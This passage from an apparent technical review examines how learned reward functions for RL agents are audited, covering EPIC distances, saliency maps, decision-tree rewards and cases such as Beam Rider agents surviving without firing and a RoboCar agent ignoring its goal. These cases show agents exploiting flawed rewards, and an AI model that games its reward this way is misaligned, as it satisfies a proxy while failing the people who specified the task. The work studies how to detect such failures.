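The choice of transitions can reverse the result. The table gives distances from the true reward on both the data used to learn the reward and the states agents visited during training.

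| Experiment | Learned reward | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on agents' states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise (Feeding) | Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| | Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Network size | Smaller | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| | Larger | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Missing inputs (Feeding) | All causal inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| | Some causal inputs hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The reward learned from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward on the reward-learning data and farther from it on the agents' states. The larger network's reward showed the same reversal, and on the agents' states it was no closer to the true reward than an uncorrelated reward would be. The differences for label noise are small and averaged over three runs, so they are weaker evidence. By contrast, the reward learned with hidden inputs was already far from the true reward on its own training data,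 where an auditor could have noticed.

The noise was mild. The simulated person chose between trajectories with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, the same model the training formula assumes, and in one experiment this mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the agents did far worse.

Even if a saliency map or a tree described each network perfectly on the reward-learning data, the reward learned from noisy labels would look more like the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels. But the noisy-label reward is worse in the states the agent visits, so an auditor who compared the two explanations could choose the wrong reward without misreading either of them.

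In an extreme example built by Gleave and colleagues, an agent in a maze has to travel around a wall to reach a goal. A reward called Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant state, where it is higher than at the goal. On transitions from an expert, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005, because the expert almost never goes near that state. On random exploration it was 0.017, still smaller than the distances of two learned rewards that produced nearly expert agents. The distance was large, at 0.397, only on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. An agent trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

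Good behaviour by an agent that trained alongside the reward is also weak evidence that the reward is correct. In the same maze, agents trained alongside two rewards learned from demonstrations scored −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates such failures for rewards learned from preferences and recommends testing learned rewards by training new agents on them. An auditor who explains a reward only on the states its original agent visited could miss the same errors.

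Tien and colleagues tried two ways of dealing with unfamiliar states. They first trained a classifier to recognise states unlike the reward-learning data and subtracted a penalty from the reward for those states. The agent exploited the combined reward and performed even worse. They then alternated between training the reward and training the agent for 50 rounds, each time adding preferences over ten of the agent's newest trajectories. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the agent still behaved poorly.

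### Removing the spurious inputs

One remedy for a network that relies on the wrong inputs is to remove them. Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs (the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates) have no direct effect on the true reward. Removing all eight drastically improved the agent's performance, and performance fell almost linearly as more of them were kept.

This did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved the difference between spoon and mouth, an input the network needs. Checking the network's inputs against a list of relevant ones would not have caught the error, because the mistake was in how the network used that input.

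Removing too many inputs can also cause failures. In a separate Feeding experiment, a robot trained with a reward network that had all the causal inputs succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. After the researchers hid information about the food, the success rate fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth while spilling its contents. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts without seeing that information. The saliency maps showed that the learned reward relied too heavily on a joint angle and on parts of the action, but they could not show that the food information was missing because they cover only the inputs a network receives.

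### Later experiments on spurious features

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid tasks with planted spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. When agents go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water looks like a sign of success, but an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

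In the task with lava, standard preference learning gave an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The main difference between runs was whether the reward network had learned the goal or the spurious feature. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another trained on the same task in the same way. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the most informative trajectories and having a simulated person sort them into a complete ranking. This raised the average to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation to 2.0, but five runs per task provide weak statistical support.

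Swapping a suspected feature can reveal such an error before anyone trains an agent. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) taught reward networks to prefer a robot that handles the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. A standard network that saw camera images judged 83.3% of new pairs correctly with the usual colours and 16.7% after the researchers swapped them. A score so far below 50% means the network was mostly following colour. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the standard methods, probably because no comparison within a task separated size from colour.

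Their remedy adds a stated reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the reward network turns the trajectory into a vector $\phi$. The method then splits off the part of $\phi$ that points along the reason:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi.$$

Training makes this part account for the preference and, in the stricter version, also penalises any difference in the rest of the reward. Accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours rose to 70.7% when the network learned two tasks together. When it learned four tasks, including two in which the larger cube was blue, accuracy reached 96.0%, compared with 53.3% for a standard network trained on the same four.

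Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, build a sensitivity test into the training of rewards from demonstrations. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each input $j$ as relevant ($m_j=1$) or irrelevant ($m_j=0$). Training then penalises

$$\mathbb E\sum_{s}\sum_j(1-m_j)\,\bigl|r(s^{(j)})-r(s)\bigr|,$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to input $j$. This is close to a saliency map that the network must keep dark for irrelevant inputs. With demonstrations on a real robot arm, it reduced regret by 44.8% compared with a method that used the instruction only as an input. The researchers calculated regret by choosing among recorded trajectories, so no agent had the chance to search for an exploit. The noise also lay between 0 and 1, and a reward that is flat over such small changes could still rise at much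 higher values. The method would not target Feeding's error either, since the position of the spoon relative to the mouth is relevant.

Other methods detect gaps in the data. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, measure how much each feature varies across demonstrations. A feature varies little when the demonstrator controls it carefully, while a wide spread may mean that the person did not care about it or did not pay attention to it. The robot names the uncertain features and asks for new demonstrations that address them. This recovered rewards more accurately than asking random questions. But the method first discards features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, which would probably include Reacher's joint speeds.

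*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets a person move objects while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only the moved object can explain a change in preference. In Feeding, moving the head of the person being fed to the other side of the spoon might supply the examples the original data lacked.

Such exploits also carry over to physical robots. Luo and colleagues ran their drawer-opening policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each condition. Training on the Robometer reward raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 8.3% to 24.2%. The wrong-drawer rate was 10.0% when the reward was the simulator's own measure of success. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

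## Decision-tree rewards that showed errors before training

Tien and colleagues drew their saliency maps after the agents had misbehaved. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) tried to build a reward that people could check before an agent was trained on it. They trained a decision tree on preferences and used its output as the agent's reward. Earlier reward trees, such as those of Bewley and colleagues, split on one named feature at a time. That doesn't suit images, where a single pixel means little, so Kalra and Brown used a different kind of split.

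### How a differentiable tree scores a state

An ordinary tree sends each input either left or right. Gradient descent can't train such a tree directly, because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes no output. A differentiable decision tree replaces the choice with a probability. The design comes from Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, who used it to imitate image classifiers. Each internal node $i$ has a weight for every input, collected in $w_i$, and a bias $b_i$. It sends the input $x$ left with probability

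$$p_i(x)=\sigma\bigl(\beta(x\cdot w_i+b_i)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the routing more decisive. The probability $P^\ell(x)$ of reaching leaf $\ell$ is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf has a fixed reward $r_\ell$, and the tree's soft reward is the average over all leaves:

$$r_{\text{soft}}(x)=\sum_{\ell}P^{\ell}(x)\,r_\ell .$$

This formula is smooth, so gradient descent can fit the nodes and leaves together, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as for a network. After training, one can also use a hard reward, which comes only from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach:

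$$r_{\text{hard}}(x)=r_{\ell^*},\qquad \ell^*=\arg\max_{\ell}P^{\ell}(x).$$

A reader can explain a hard reward by following one path from the root to a leaf, but a soft reward depends on every node in the tree.

The soft and hard rewards can differ widely. Suppose the root sends a state left with probability 0.6, where it reaches one of two equally likely leaves, each worth 1. On the right, both leaves are worth 0, and the state reaches one of them with probability 0.9. The soft reward is 0.6. The hard reward is 0 because the most likely leaf is on the right, with probability $0.4\times0.9=0.36$, compared with 0.3 for each leaf on the left.

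### A missing boundary in CartPole

In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart along a track to keep a pole balanced on it. The true reward is 1 at each step if the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. Kalra and Brown recorded a randomly acting agent and used the true reward to label 2,000 pairs of 20-step clips. Under random actions, the pole usually falls long before the cart reaches the 2.4-unit limit, so the clips contain little information about where the cart should be.

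They trained a tree with three internal nodes and four leaves. The reward has only two inputs, the cart's position and the pole's angle, so they could plot each node's routing probability as a heatmap over both. Most of the routing depended on the angle, and small angles led to a reward of 1. No boundary clearly separated permitted cart positions from forbidden ones.

The researchers then trained agents with the cart starting either near the centre or at the edge, between 2.35 and 2.45 units from the centre. The table shows the average true return over ten runs, where the maximum return is 200.

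| Start | Tree, soft reward | Tree, hard reward | Neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the edge | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

The tree's reward seemed fine when agents started at the centre, because an agent that balances the pole there also tends to stay on the track. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, by analogy with a silent bug in a program. A reward network trained on the same data also failed at the edge. The network's lower return from the centre seems to have another cause, since three of its ten agents apparently forgot what they had learned during training.

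The heatmaps don't show why the boundary is missing. Each of the tree's three nodes divides the plane of positions and angles along a straight line, and the states with a true reward of 1 form a rectangle in that plane. Three lines can't form the four sides of a rectangle, so a hard tree of this size could not have represented the true reward even with perfect data. The neural network also failed, even though it didn't have this restriction, so the lack of data is probably enough to explain the missing boundary.

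Kalra and Brown argue that the tree revealed the error before training, whereas they had to train an agent to find it in the network. But a heatmap of the network's output over the same two inputs should have revealed it too. Even two runs of the network might have been enough, with the pole upright and the cart first at 0 and then at 3. In either case, the auditor has to know that position matters, because the error is an omission and the heatmap doesn't contain a suspicious feature.

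The plotted range matters too, because a node can combine inputs. Suppose the robot from the worked example has a reward tree with one node, $p=\sigma(2-d+0.05v)$, whose left leaf is worth 1 and whose right leaf is worth 0. At the speeds in the training data, the boundary between the leaves is at a distance of 2.0 to 2.1, so speed would hardly seem to matter in a heatmap of that range. At a speed of 100, the boundary is at a distance of 7, and circling at a distance of 4 earns a soft reward of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for resting on the target. The exploit still works, although its reward can't exceed the value of the best leaf.

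### Reading nodes that take images

Kalra and Brown next used grids in which every square showed a handwritten digit and the true reward was the digit's value. They trained a tree with three internal nodes for the digits 0 to 3. To interpret a node, they started from a blank image, switched each pixel on and off in turn, and recorded how much the routing probability changed.

The resulting heatmaps resembled parts of digits. The root node sent 1s and 2s left and 0s and 3s right. The left node separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke of the 1, and the right node separated 3s from 0s partly by the point in the middle of the 3.

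These heatmaps are global explanations of the nodes because a pixel has the same weight in every image. Switching on pixel $j$ of a blank image changes the probability from $\sigma(\beta b)$ to $\sigma(\beta(w_j+b))$, so the heatmap displays the node's weights.

The type of leaf affected how well agents performed. In one version, each leaf learned probabilities for four possible rewards: 0, 1, 2 and 3. The most probable reward in every leaf was 0 or 3, and agents earned only 71.7% of the best possible return. In the other version, each leaf learned a single value between a minimum and a maximum. Agents then earned 98.1% with the soft reward and 95.3% with the hard one, compared with 99.5% for a convolutional network.

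The tree for all ten digits had a depth of 4, with 15 internal nodes and 16 leaves. Agents trained on its soft reward earned 97.3% of the best possible return, almost as much as with the network (97.7%), but the researchers found the tree hard to interpret. The root roughly separated upright shapes from curved ones, so 2s, 3s, 5s and 8s could take either branch depending on the handwriting. Hard outputs also became less accurate, ranking 81.8% of held-out pairs of paths correctly, compared with 90.8% for soft outputs.

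### Beam Rider and Breakout

For the Atari games, the researchers reused preference data from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* and used that paper's reward network, T-REX, as the baseline. The input was again four game frames with the score masked, and the trees again had three internal nodes, but each node now passed the image through a convolutional layer before computing its probability. A pixel's effect therefore depends on the pixels around it, so no single heatmap can describe a node for every image.

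Kalra and Brown instead sorted game states at each node by their probability of going left, then displayed the states with the highest and lowest probabilities. They call this a hybrid explanation. The tree's structure is global, since every state passes through the same root and all rewards come from the same four leaves. But the pictures show only how a node routes particular screens, so the reader has to guess the rule that connects them.

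In Beam Rider, the player shoots at approaching enemy ships. The root sent screens with a hit to the left and screens with a miss to the right. The left node then gave a reward of 1 to screens where a shot seemed about to hit and 0 to screens with the yellow flash of an enemy that had just been destroyed. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and Kalra and Brown concluded that the tree did not distinguish between the two events. In various runs, agents trained on the tree later moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing. Agents trained on the T-REX network did the same, but the researchers had not found a flaw in that network beforehand.

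In Breakout, the tree's root separated screens with many missing bricks from screens with few. The researchers found no sign that the tree detected the ball hitting a brick, which earns the points. They count this as another silent misalignment, because an agent has to hit bricks to remove them.

The preference data may have encouraged this error. When the 2019 researchers compared clips from two games, they took the clip from the better game at the same point as the other clip or later. They note that this favours rewards that rise as a game progresses, and the number of missing bricks rises in that way.

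An agent rewarded for missing bricks keeps receiving reward at every step after a brick is gone, while the true reward counts each brick once. In Breakout, a new wall appears after the player clears the old one, which would lower the reward for missing bricks. A good enough agent could therefore get more reward by leaving the last brick in place. Kalra and Brown's agents averaged at most 83.5 points, far too few to clear a wall, so the experiment could not show whether this would happen.

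### Unused leaves and hard outputs

Some leaves in the Atari trees never received any states. In Breakout, both lower nodes sent everything left, so the tree had only one working split. The researchers retrained the trees with a penalty from Frosst and Hinton that encourages nodes to use both branches. If $\alpha_i$ is the average share of inputs that node $i$ sends left, the penalty is

$$C=-\lambda\sum_i\tfrac12\bigl[\log\alpha_i+\log(1-\alpha_i)\bigr],$$

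which is smallest when every node splits its inputs evenly. This could make a rare exploit harder to find. A node that isolates a flash seen in 2% of frames adds 1.97 to the sum, while an even split adds 0.69. Frosst and Hinton themselves note that even splits make less sense deeper in the tree, and they weaken the penalty there.

The table gives the agents' game scores over ten runs. The middle average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, because a few runs scored far above the rest.

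| Reward | Breakout, mean | Breakout, middle average | Beam Rider, mean | Beam Rider, middle average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft | 20.2 | 12.8 | 237.2 | 94.9 |
| Tree, hard | 50.0 | 16.6 | 189.4 | 64.1 |
| Tree with penalty, soft | 83.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 30.2 |
| Tree with penalty, hard | 51.5 | 15.0 | 107.6 | 7.6 |
| T-REX network | 58.3 | 48.9 | 323.1 | 254.9 |

The network had the best middle average in both games. The penalty improved results in Breakout but worsened them in Beam Rider, where the retrained tree still handled the flash incorrectly.

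Kalra and Brown conclude that hard outputs seem to hurt performance in complex games, but the evidence is mixed. Soft outputs did better in three of the four comparisons by the middle average but in only two by the mean. Although the hard reward is easier to read, the researchers suspect it is too sparse to learn from easily. It stays constant within a leaf, so an agent gets no signal until it reaches another leaf, whereas the soft reward changes gradually along the way.

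Converting a soft tree into a hard one after training can also lose information. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) show this for trees that choose an agent's actions in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Their method also makes hard decisions during training and passes gradients through the rounding step unchanged. The same technique would fit the hard reward directly to preferences, but it would not make the reward less sparse.

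### How far the tree predicted the behaviour

Beam Rider is the strongest case for reading a reward before training. Kalra and Brown could see from the tree that it treated the yellow flash wrongly, and the agents then behaved badly in a way that fits the error. But the tree doesn't imply that agents will stop firing. An agent could stop firing to avoid the flash, or it could fire as often as possible, because every screen with a shot about to hit earns the maximum reward, which might outweigh the effect of the brief flash afterwards. Which strategy earns more reward depends on how long each type of screen lasts and on the values of the other leaves.

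Another, simpler possible explanation for survival without firing is that all the leaves held rewards between 0 and 1, so a longer game could only add to the return. The researchers chose this range for simplicity, reasoning that shifting or scaling a reward doesn't change the best policy. Shifting is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but a game of Beam Rider ends when the player runs out of lives. An agent that averages 0.5 per step collects 500 in 1,000 steps and 1,000 in 2,000 steps, whether or not it hits anything. If the leaves ranged from −1 to 0 instead, the same tree would favour losing quickly. Training agents on a shifted version would help show how much of the behaviour came from the flash.

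The evidence that the T-REX network had the same flaw is weaker. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, the Beam Rider screen with the highest learned reward showed the player destroying an enemy ship, and the one with the lowest showed the player losing a life. That network evidently distinguished the two events, at least on those screens. Agents trained on it averaged 3,335.7 points in the best of three runs, more than twice the score of the best demonstration and about ten times the T-REX score in the table above.

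Kalra and Brown used a different training algorithm and averaged over all ten runs, so part of the gap may come from the agents' training. Their Atari comparison lacks an agent trained on the true score, which would have helped distinguish a bad reward from bad training. They could also have checked whether the learned rewards scored a passive game above a game with many hits, as Tien and colleagues did for their robots.

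Researchers can also sort states without a tree. The 2019 study searched for the states with the highest and lowest outputs from a reward network. In Breakout, the highest-scoring screen had many bricks missing and the lowest had none missing, so the preference for missing bricks was already visible. A tree also lets researchers sort states at each internal node, which can reveal a distinction that the final reward obscures.

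Two findings from other networks suggest that interpreting a node from its extreme examples can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that the sentences that most activated a single neuron in a language model often shared a clear pattern, but that the pattern changed when the sentences came from another dataset. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a known bias that appeared in examples with mid-range activations but not in the most strongly activating ones. A Beam Rider node could likewise follow a different rule on screens that only a trained agent reaches, or on the many screens between the two extremes.

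The sample is also small, with errors reported in one control task and two games. The digit trees looked sound and produced good agents, so the method didn't flag every tree. But the people reading the trees had designed the experiments and knew the true rewards.

### Distilling existing networks

Because each tree was itself the reward, these experiments don't show whether a tree can reveal the errors of an existing reward network. Kalra and Brown left that to future work, proposing to distil networks with known exploits into trees. Such a tree would be a surrogate, so its fidelity to the network would again be uncertain.

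The original work on soft trees gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost when a tree replaces a network. On handwritten digits, Frosst and Hinton's tree reached 94.5% accuracy when trained on the correct labels and 96.8% when trained on a mixture of those labels and a network's predictions. The network reached 99.2%, so even the better tree made about four times as many errors. A tree distilled from a reward network would usually have no correct labels to train on.

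As of late 2026, nobody seems to have distilled an image-based reward network into a decision tree, though researchers have continued to distil agents' policies. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) fits a tree to a policy network's actions, then simplifies it step by step and measures performance after each cut. Applying the same procedure to a reward tree could show which cut removes the response to a suspected exploit.

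Two of the distilled trees in *ReShap* (2026), for agents playing Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, have only a single leaf because each agent repeated one action throughout its recorded play. A reward network that gives nearly the same output on all recorded states could also yield a single-leaf tree.

The closest work on rewards deals with text. Li (2025) adapted a language model's reward model to rate responses on five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A decision tree of depth 3 then uses the differences between two responses' ratings to predict which one people prefer. Li trained the tree on human choices, so it is part of the new reward model, not an imitation of the old one. A reader can follow the tree's decisions, but the five ratings come from a neural network that the tree does not explain.

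## A reward tree for aircraft handling, read leaf by leaf

The reward trees of Bewley and colleagues, unlike Li's tree, split on quantities a person can check directly, such as altitude and distance. In their three simulated tasks, an agent flies a fast jet. In Follow, it turns onto another jet's straight path and stays with it. In Chase, it pursues a jet that turns at random, and in Land, it approaches a runway.

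They examined one Chase tree in detail. The true reward in Chase is

$$R=-\bigl(|\text{dist}-20|+10\,\text{los}+5\,\text{roll}+100\,[\text{alt}<50]\bigr).$$

The agent should stay 20 units from the other jet, keep its nose pointed at that jet ($\text{los}$ is the angle between the nose and the direction to the jet), and fly with level wings. The last term subtracts 100 whenever the altitude is below 50. The researchers used this formula to generate preferences and to check the finished tree, but the learning method received only the preferences.

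### From preferences to leaves

Bewley and Lecue (2022) introduced the method in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. Its trees are axis-aligned, meaning that each rule compares one feature with one threshold, so every leaf is a box in feature space. These trees aren't differentiable, unlike those of Kalra and Brown, so the method can't fit them by gradient descent and instead builds them in four steps.

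The method first estimates a return $g_i$ for each whole trajectory $i$, ignoring what happened inside it. It chooses the estimates that best fit the preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. For Chase, it then shifts them so that the worst trajectory has a value of 0.

The second step divides these returns among the leaves. If trajectory $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps and spends $n_{il}$ of them in leaf $l$, the leaf's reward is

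$$r_l=\frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,g_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}}.$$

Suppose one 20-step trajectory has an estimated return of 40, or 2 per step, and another has 10, or 0.5 per step. A leaf with three steps from the first and nine from the second gets a reward of $(3\times2+9\times0.5)/12=0.875$. A state therefore gets a high reward if good trajectories pass through it, whether or not it helped make them good.

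In the third step, the tree grows from a single leaf. The method tries splitting every leaf on every feature and threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the fewest preferences mispredicted. Bewley and Lecue had used the variance rule of ordinary regression trees, which is faster but less directly related to the preferences. Growth stops when no single split helps or the tree has 100 leaves.

The last step prunes the tree by merging two leaves at a time until only the root remains. The method then keeps the tree from this sequence with the lowest total of prediction errors plus a small penalty per leaf.

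After each training flight, a simulated judge compares the new trajectory with a few earlier ones, and the method regrows the tree from scratch. The agent uses that tree as its reward on the next flight. Each run had 200 flights and 1,000 preferences. The 30 features available to the tree, which the researchers had designed with aerospace engineers, included every feature in the true rewards.

### The cost in performance

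Bewley and colleagues compared the trees with neural reward networks trained in the same loop. They scaled regret so that 0 matches an agent that uses the true reward and 1 matches an agent that acts at random. The table gives the median of ten runs.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
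| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

With the new rule, a tree of about 20 leaves performs 4 to 12 percentage points worse than a network. The gap is largest in Follow, whose true reward is linear and would need many leaves to approximate. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap may shrink as the true reward becomes less linear, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

In Follow and Land, the trees predicted the direction of the preferences more accurately than the networks, but the agents trained on the trees performed worse.

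The simulated judge made no mistakes in these runs. In separate tests, performance with both kinds of reward did not drop significantly until about 20% of the judge's answers were wrong. Using only a quarter of the data also caused no major drop.

### Auditing the Chase tree

The tree that Bewley and colleagues examined was the best of the ten Chase runs, with 17 leaves and a regret of −0.011. Its reward correlates with the true reward at 0.903 over all the timesteps in its training flights. It uses all four features of the true reward in broadly the right way, and it splits at an altitude of exactly 50 and assigns low rewards below that.

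Agents using this tree flew below the altitude limit in 8 of 500 test flights. These violations were exploits only if the tree rewarded them. If the aircraft was in a low-reward leaf, the agent lost learned reward too, and the fault was in its planning. But the altitude rule may not cover every situation. Leaf 16 contains several timesteps with very low true reward, and Bewley and colleagues suggest splitting it further, perhaps at an altitude of 50. If those timesteps were below the limit, the tree gave them the same reward as the safe ones in that leaf. The paper does not report which leaves the eight flights entered, so we can't tell whether the violations were exploits.

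The tree has no rule for the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so moving from 43 to 20 earns no learned reward unless it changes some other feature. The same move raises the true reward by 23 points per step. Bewley and colleagues suspect that too few preferences depended on this difference. The flaw may hardly matter in flights of 20 steps, since the agent spends much of that time catching up. In longer flights, the agent would probably settle at any distance below 43.3.

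Several features in the tree do not appear in the true reward. One is closing speed, which the tree penalises when it is positive, meaning that the jets are moving apart. This may have helped the agent by rewarding progress before it reached the other jet. If later rewards are not discounted, a penalty proportional to the increase in distance would be harmless potential shaping, but the tree uses a step instead, which may not be harmless. The slightly negative regret is consistent with the extra features having helped, but the researchers did not test this by removing them.

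Leaf 13 is the strangest. It contains only one of the 4,000 training timesteps, at a distance of more than 73. That timestep comes from trajectory 77, the eighth best of the 200 by true return. The averaging formula sets the leaf's reward to that trajectory's estimated return per step. Most other leaves average over good and bad flights, so leaf 13 probably has one of the highest rewards in the tree, even though the true reward at that distance is below −53.

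Bewley and Lecue had already found a more severe version of this problem. When they fitted leaf rewards by least squares, a leaf got an extreme value if only an unusually good or bad trajectory had entered it, even for a single timestep. Averaging keeps every leaf's reward within the range of the trajectories' per-step returns, but one timestep can still determine a leaf's reward.

Nobody tested whether an agent would exploit leaf 13. The low regret suggests that agents did not spend most flights there, because doing so would have lost a lot of true reward. However, at each step the agent looked only ten steps ahead and tried only about 200 sequences of actions, so it could have missed a small region that a more thorough search would find. One could test this directly by starting the aircraft inside the leaf and checking whether the agent keeps it there.

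The training loop would probably correct such an exploit while the researchers were still collecting preferences. Suppose leaf 13 has a reward of 2, and the agent then spends a whole 20-step flight there. If the judge ranks that flight last, with an estimated return of 0, the leaf's reward falls to $2/21\approx0.1$. Once the researchers stop collecting preferences, the reward stays fixed, and an agent that finds the leaf later can keep exploiting it.

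### One flight and the preferences behind it

The tree also explains individual flights. Trajectory 191 is one of the few that broke the altitude limit, and its 20 timesteps pass through leaves 16, 15, 11 and 7. The reward rises gradually over the first 16 steps as the distance falls to between 43.3 and 73, then drops sharply when the aircraft's altitude falls below 50. Bewley and colleagues turned this path into a short text listing the rules that applied at each step, which a trainee pilot could use to see where a flight went wrong.

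The path also gives exact counterfactual edits. Changing the state alters the reward only if the change crosses a threshold on the path, so a reader can find the smallest useful change without a search. A saliency map would be nearly useless here because the gradient is zero everywhere inside a leaf.

A leaf's reward can be traced further back, to the preferences that produced it. Leaf 1 covers low-altitude states and has a low reward. It contains 30 timesteps from four trajectories. Bewley and colleagues searched for preferences between a trajectory that visited leaf 1 and one that visited the neighbouring leaf 2, which is on the safe side of the altitude limit. In all 49 they found, the judge had chosen the trajectory that stayed out of leaf 1.

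These 49 preferences all involve the same four flights, so they are weaker evidence than 49 independent judgments. The judge also compared whole flights, and the four might have been poor for other reasons. The most informative cases are those in which the preferred flight also had a low estimated return. For example, the judge preferred trajectory 43, one such flight, to trajectory 21, which had entered leaf 1.

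Tracing leaf 13 in the same way leads to one timestep of one flight. An auditor could then request more comparisons of flights that pass through the leaf's region. An auditor can't similarly trace a neural network's output to a handful of preferences, because every preference can affect every weight.

### Why the two accounts agree, and what they leave out

The rules and rewards in the local explanation of a flight can't contradict those in the global one, because each path is a branch of the full tree and the tree is the reward function. Summaries of these rules and rewards can still disagree, as the feature rankings did in the robot gripper example.

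This agreement comes with a cruder reward. Every state in a leaf gets the same value, so the tree can't steadily increase the reward for getting closer to 20 without many more splits. As in the worked example, a leaf's value also applies far beyond its data, and nothing in leaf 13's rules shows that its reward is based on a single timestep. An auditor should therefore see the number of timesteps and trajectories in each leaf alongside its reward.

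### Flawed trees that agents exploited

Bewley and Lecue's earlier experiments include clearer cases of exploitation. In RoboCar, a simulated car has to drive around four obstacles to a goal. In a survey, 62 people supplied 620 comparisons of recorded drives, and the method learned a tree with eight leaves from these comparisons. The table groups some of the leaves.

| Condition | Reward per step |
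|---|---|
| Within 1.16 of the goal | 0.613 |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | 0.047 |
| Farther away, outside a central corridor | −0.565 or −0.458 |
| Farther away, in the corridor, facing away from the goal | 0.254 or 0.149 |
| Farther away, in the corridor, at any other bearing | −0.050 or −0.410 |

The first two rows make sense, but the others do not. The corridor runs straight ahead of the car's starting position. Most successful drives in the data had a goal in that direction, so they rarely left the corridor. The tree rewards facing away from the goal because successful drives often turned away to get around an obstacle, while many failed ones drove straight at the goal and got stuck. A penalty for touching obstacles would have captured this difference, but the tree did not use the contact sensor included in the car's inputs.

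In some episodes the trained agents reached the goal, while in others they ignored it and stayed in the corridor. In episode 950, the car spent 57 steps far from the goal, 39 at middle distance and 104 beside it. In episode 975, it drove straight ahead for all 200 steps with the goal behind it. The leaf rewards add up to 62.7 for the first drive and 50.8 for the second, so the tree seems to give a higher total for reaching the goal.

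However, the agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99, and the reward for reaching the goal comes late. If the first car passed through the three distances in order, the discounted returns from the start are about 13.8 for reaching the goal and 22.0 for driving away. Someone who knew the leaf rewards, the discount and the likely travel time could have predicted this exploit before training. Bewley and Lecue diagnosed it by reading the tree after they had seen the agents' behaviour.

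Two other trees had high-reward leaves that were too large. In these experiments, one of the researchers gave feedback while the agent trained, and stopped after 100 episodes. In FoodLava, a maze task, the best leaf extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped inside the leaf without reaching the food. In LunarLander, the tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. In both tasks, the agent's true performance declined after the reward became fixed, although the learned reward stayed high. The Chase tree would probably lead to the same behaviour as the FoodLava tree in longer flights, since it also has no rule to draw the agent further in.

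The researchers then repeated both experiments with about the same number of comparisons, spread over 300 episodes in FoodLava and 190 in LunarLander. The new FoodLava leaf stayed within the food region. The new LunarLander tree rewarded slow descent and penalised falling faster than 0.55, and the agent landed softly. Each version ran only once, with one person giving feedback. Still, the results support collecting preferences long enough to catch the behaviour that a flawed leaf encourages.

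### Later work

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) presents the same Chase tree to an aviation audience. Bewley and colleagues propose learning a separate tree for each expert, so that readers could compare the experts' priorities and find inconsistencies. The preferences were still synthetic, and studies with real aircraft-handling experts are left to future work. Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (awarded in 2024), lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains and better algorithms for learning larger trees as future work.

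## What people and predictive models learn from each kind of explanation

A reader can understand every rule in a reward tree and still fail to predict how the reward will score new behaviour. A direct test is to show someone a set of explanations and then ask them to make predictions about behaviour outside that set. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Jan Wehner and colleagues ran this test on a neural network instead of a person. Other researchers have run versions of it with people, but mostly with explanations of agents or hand-written rewards.

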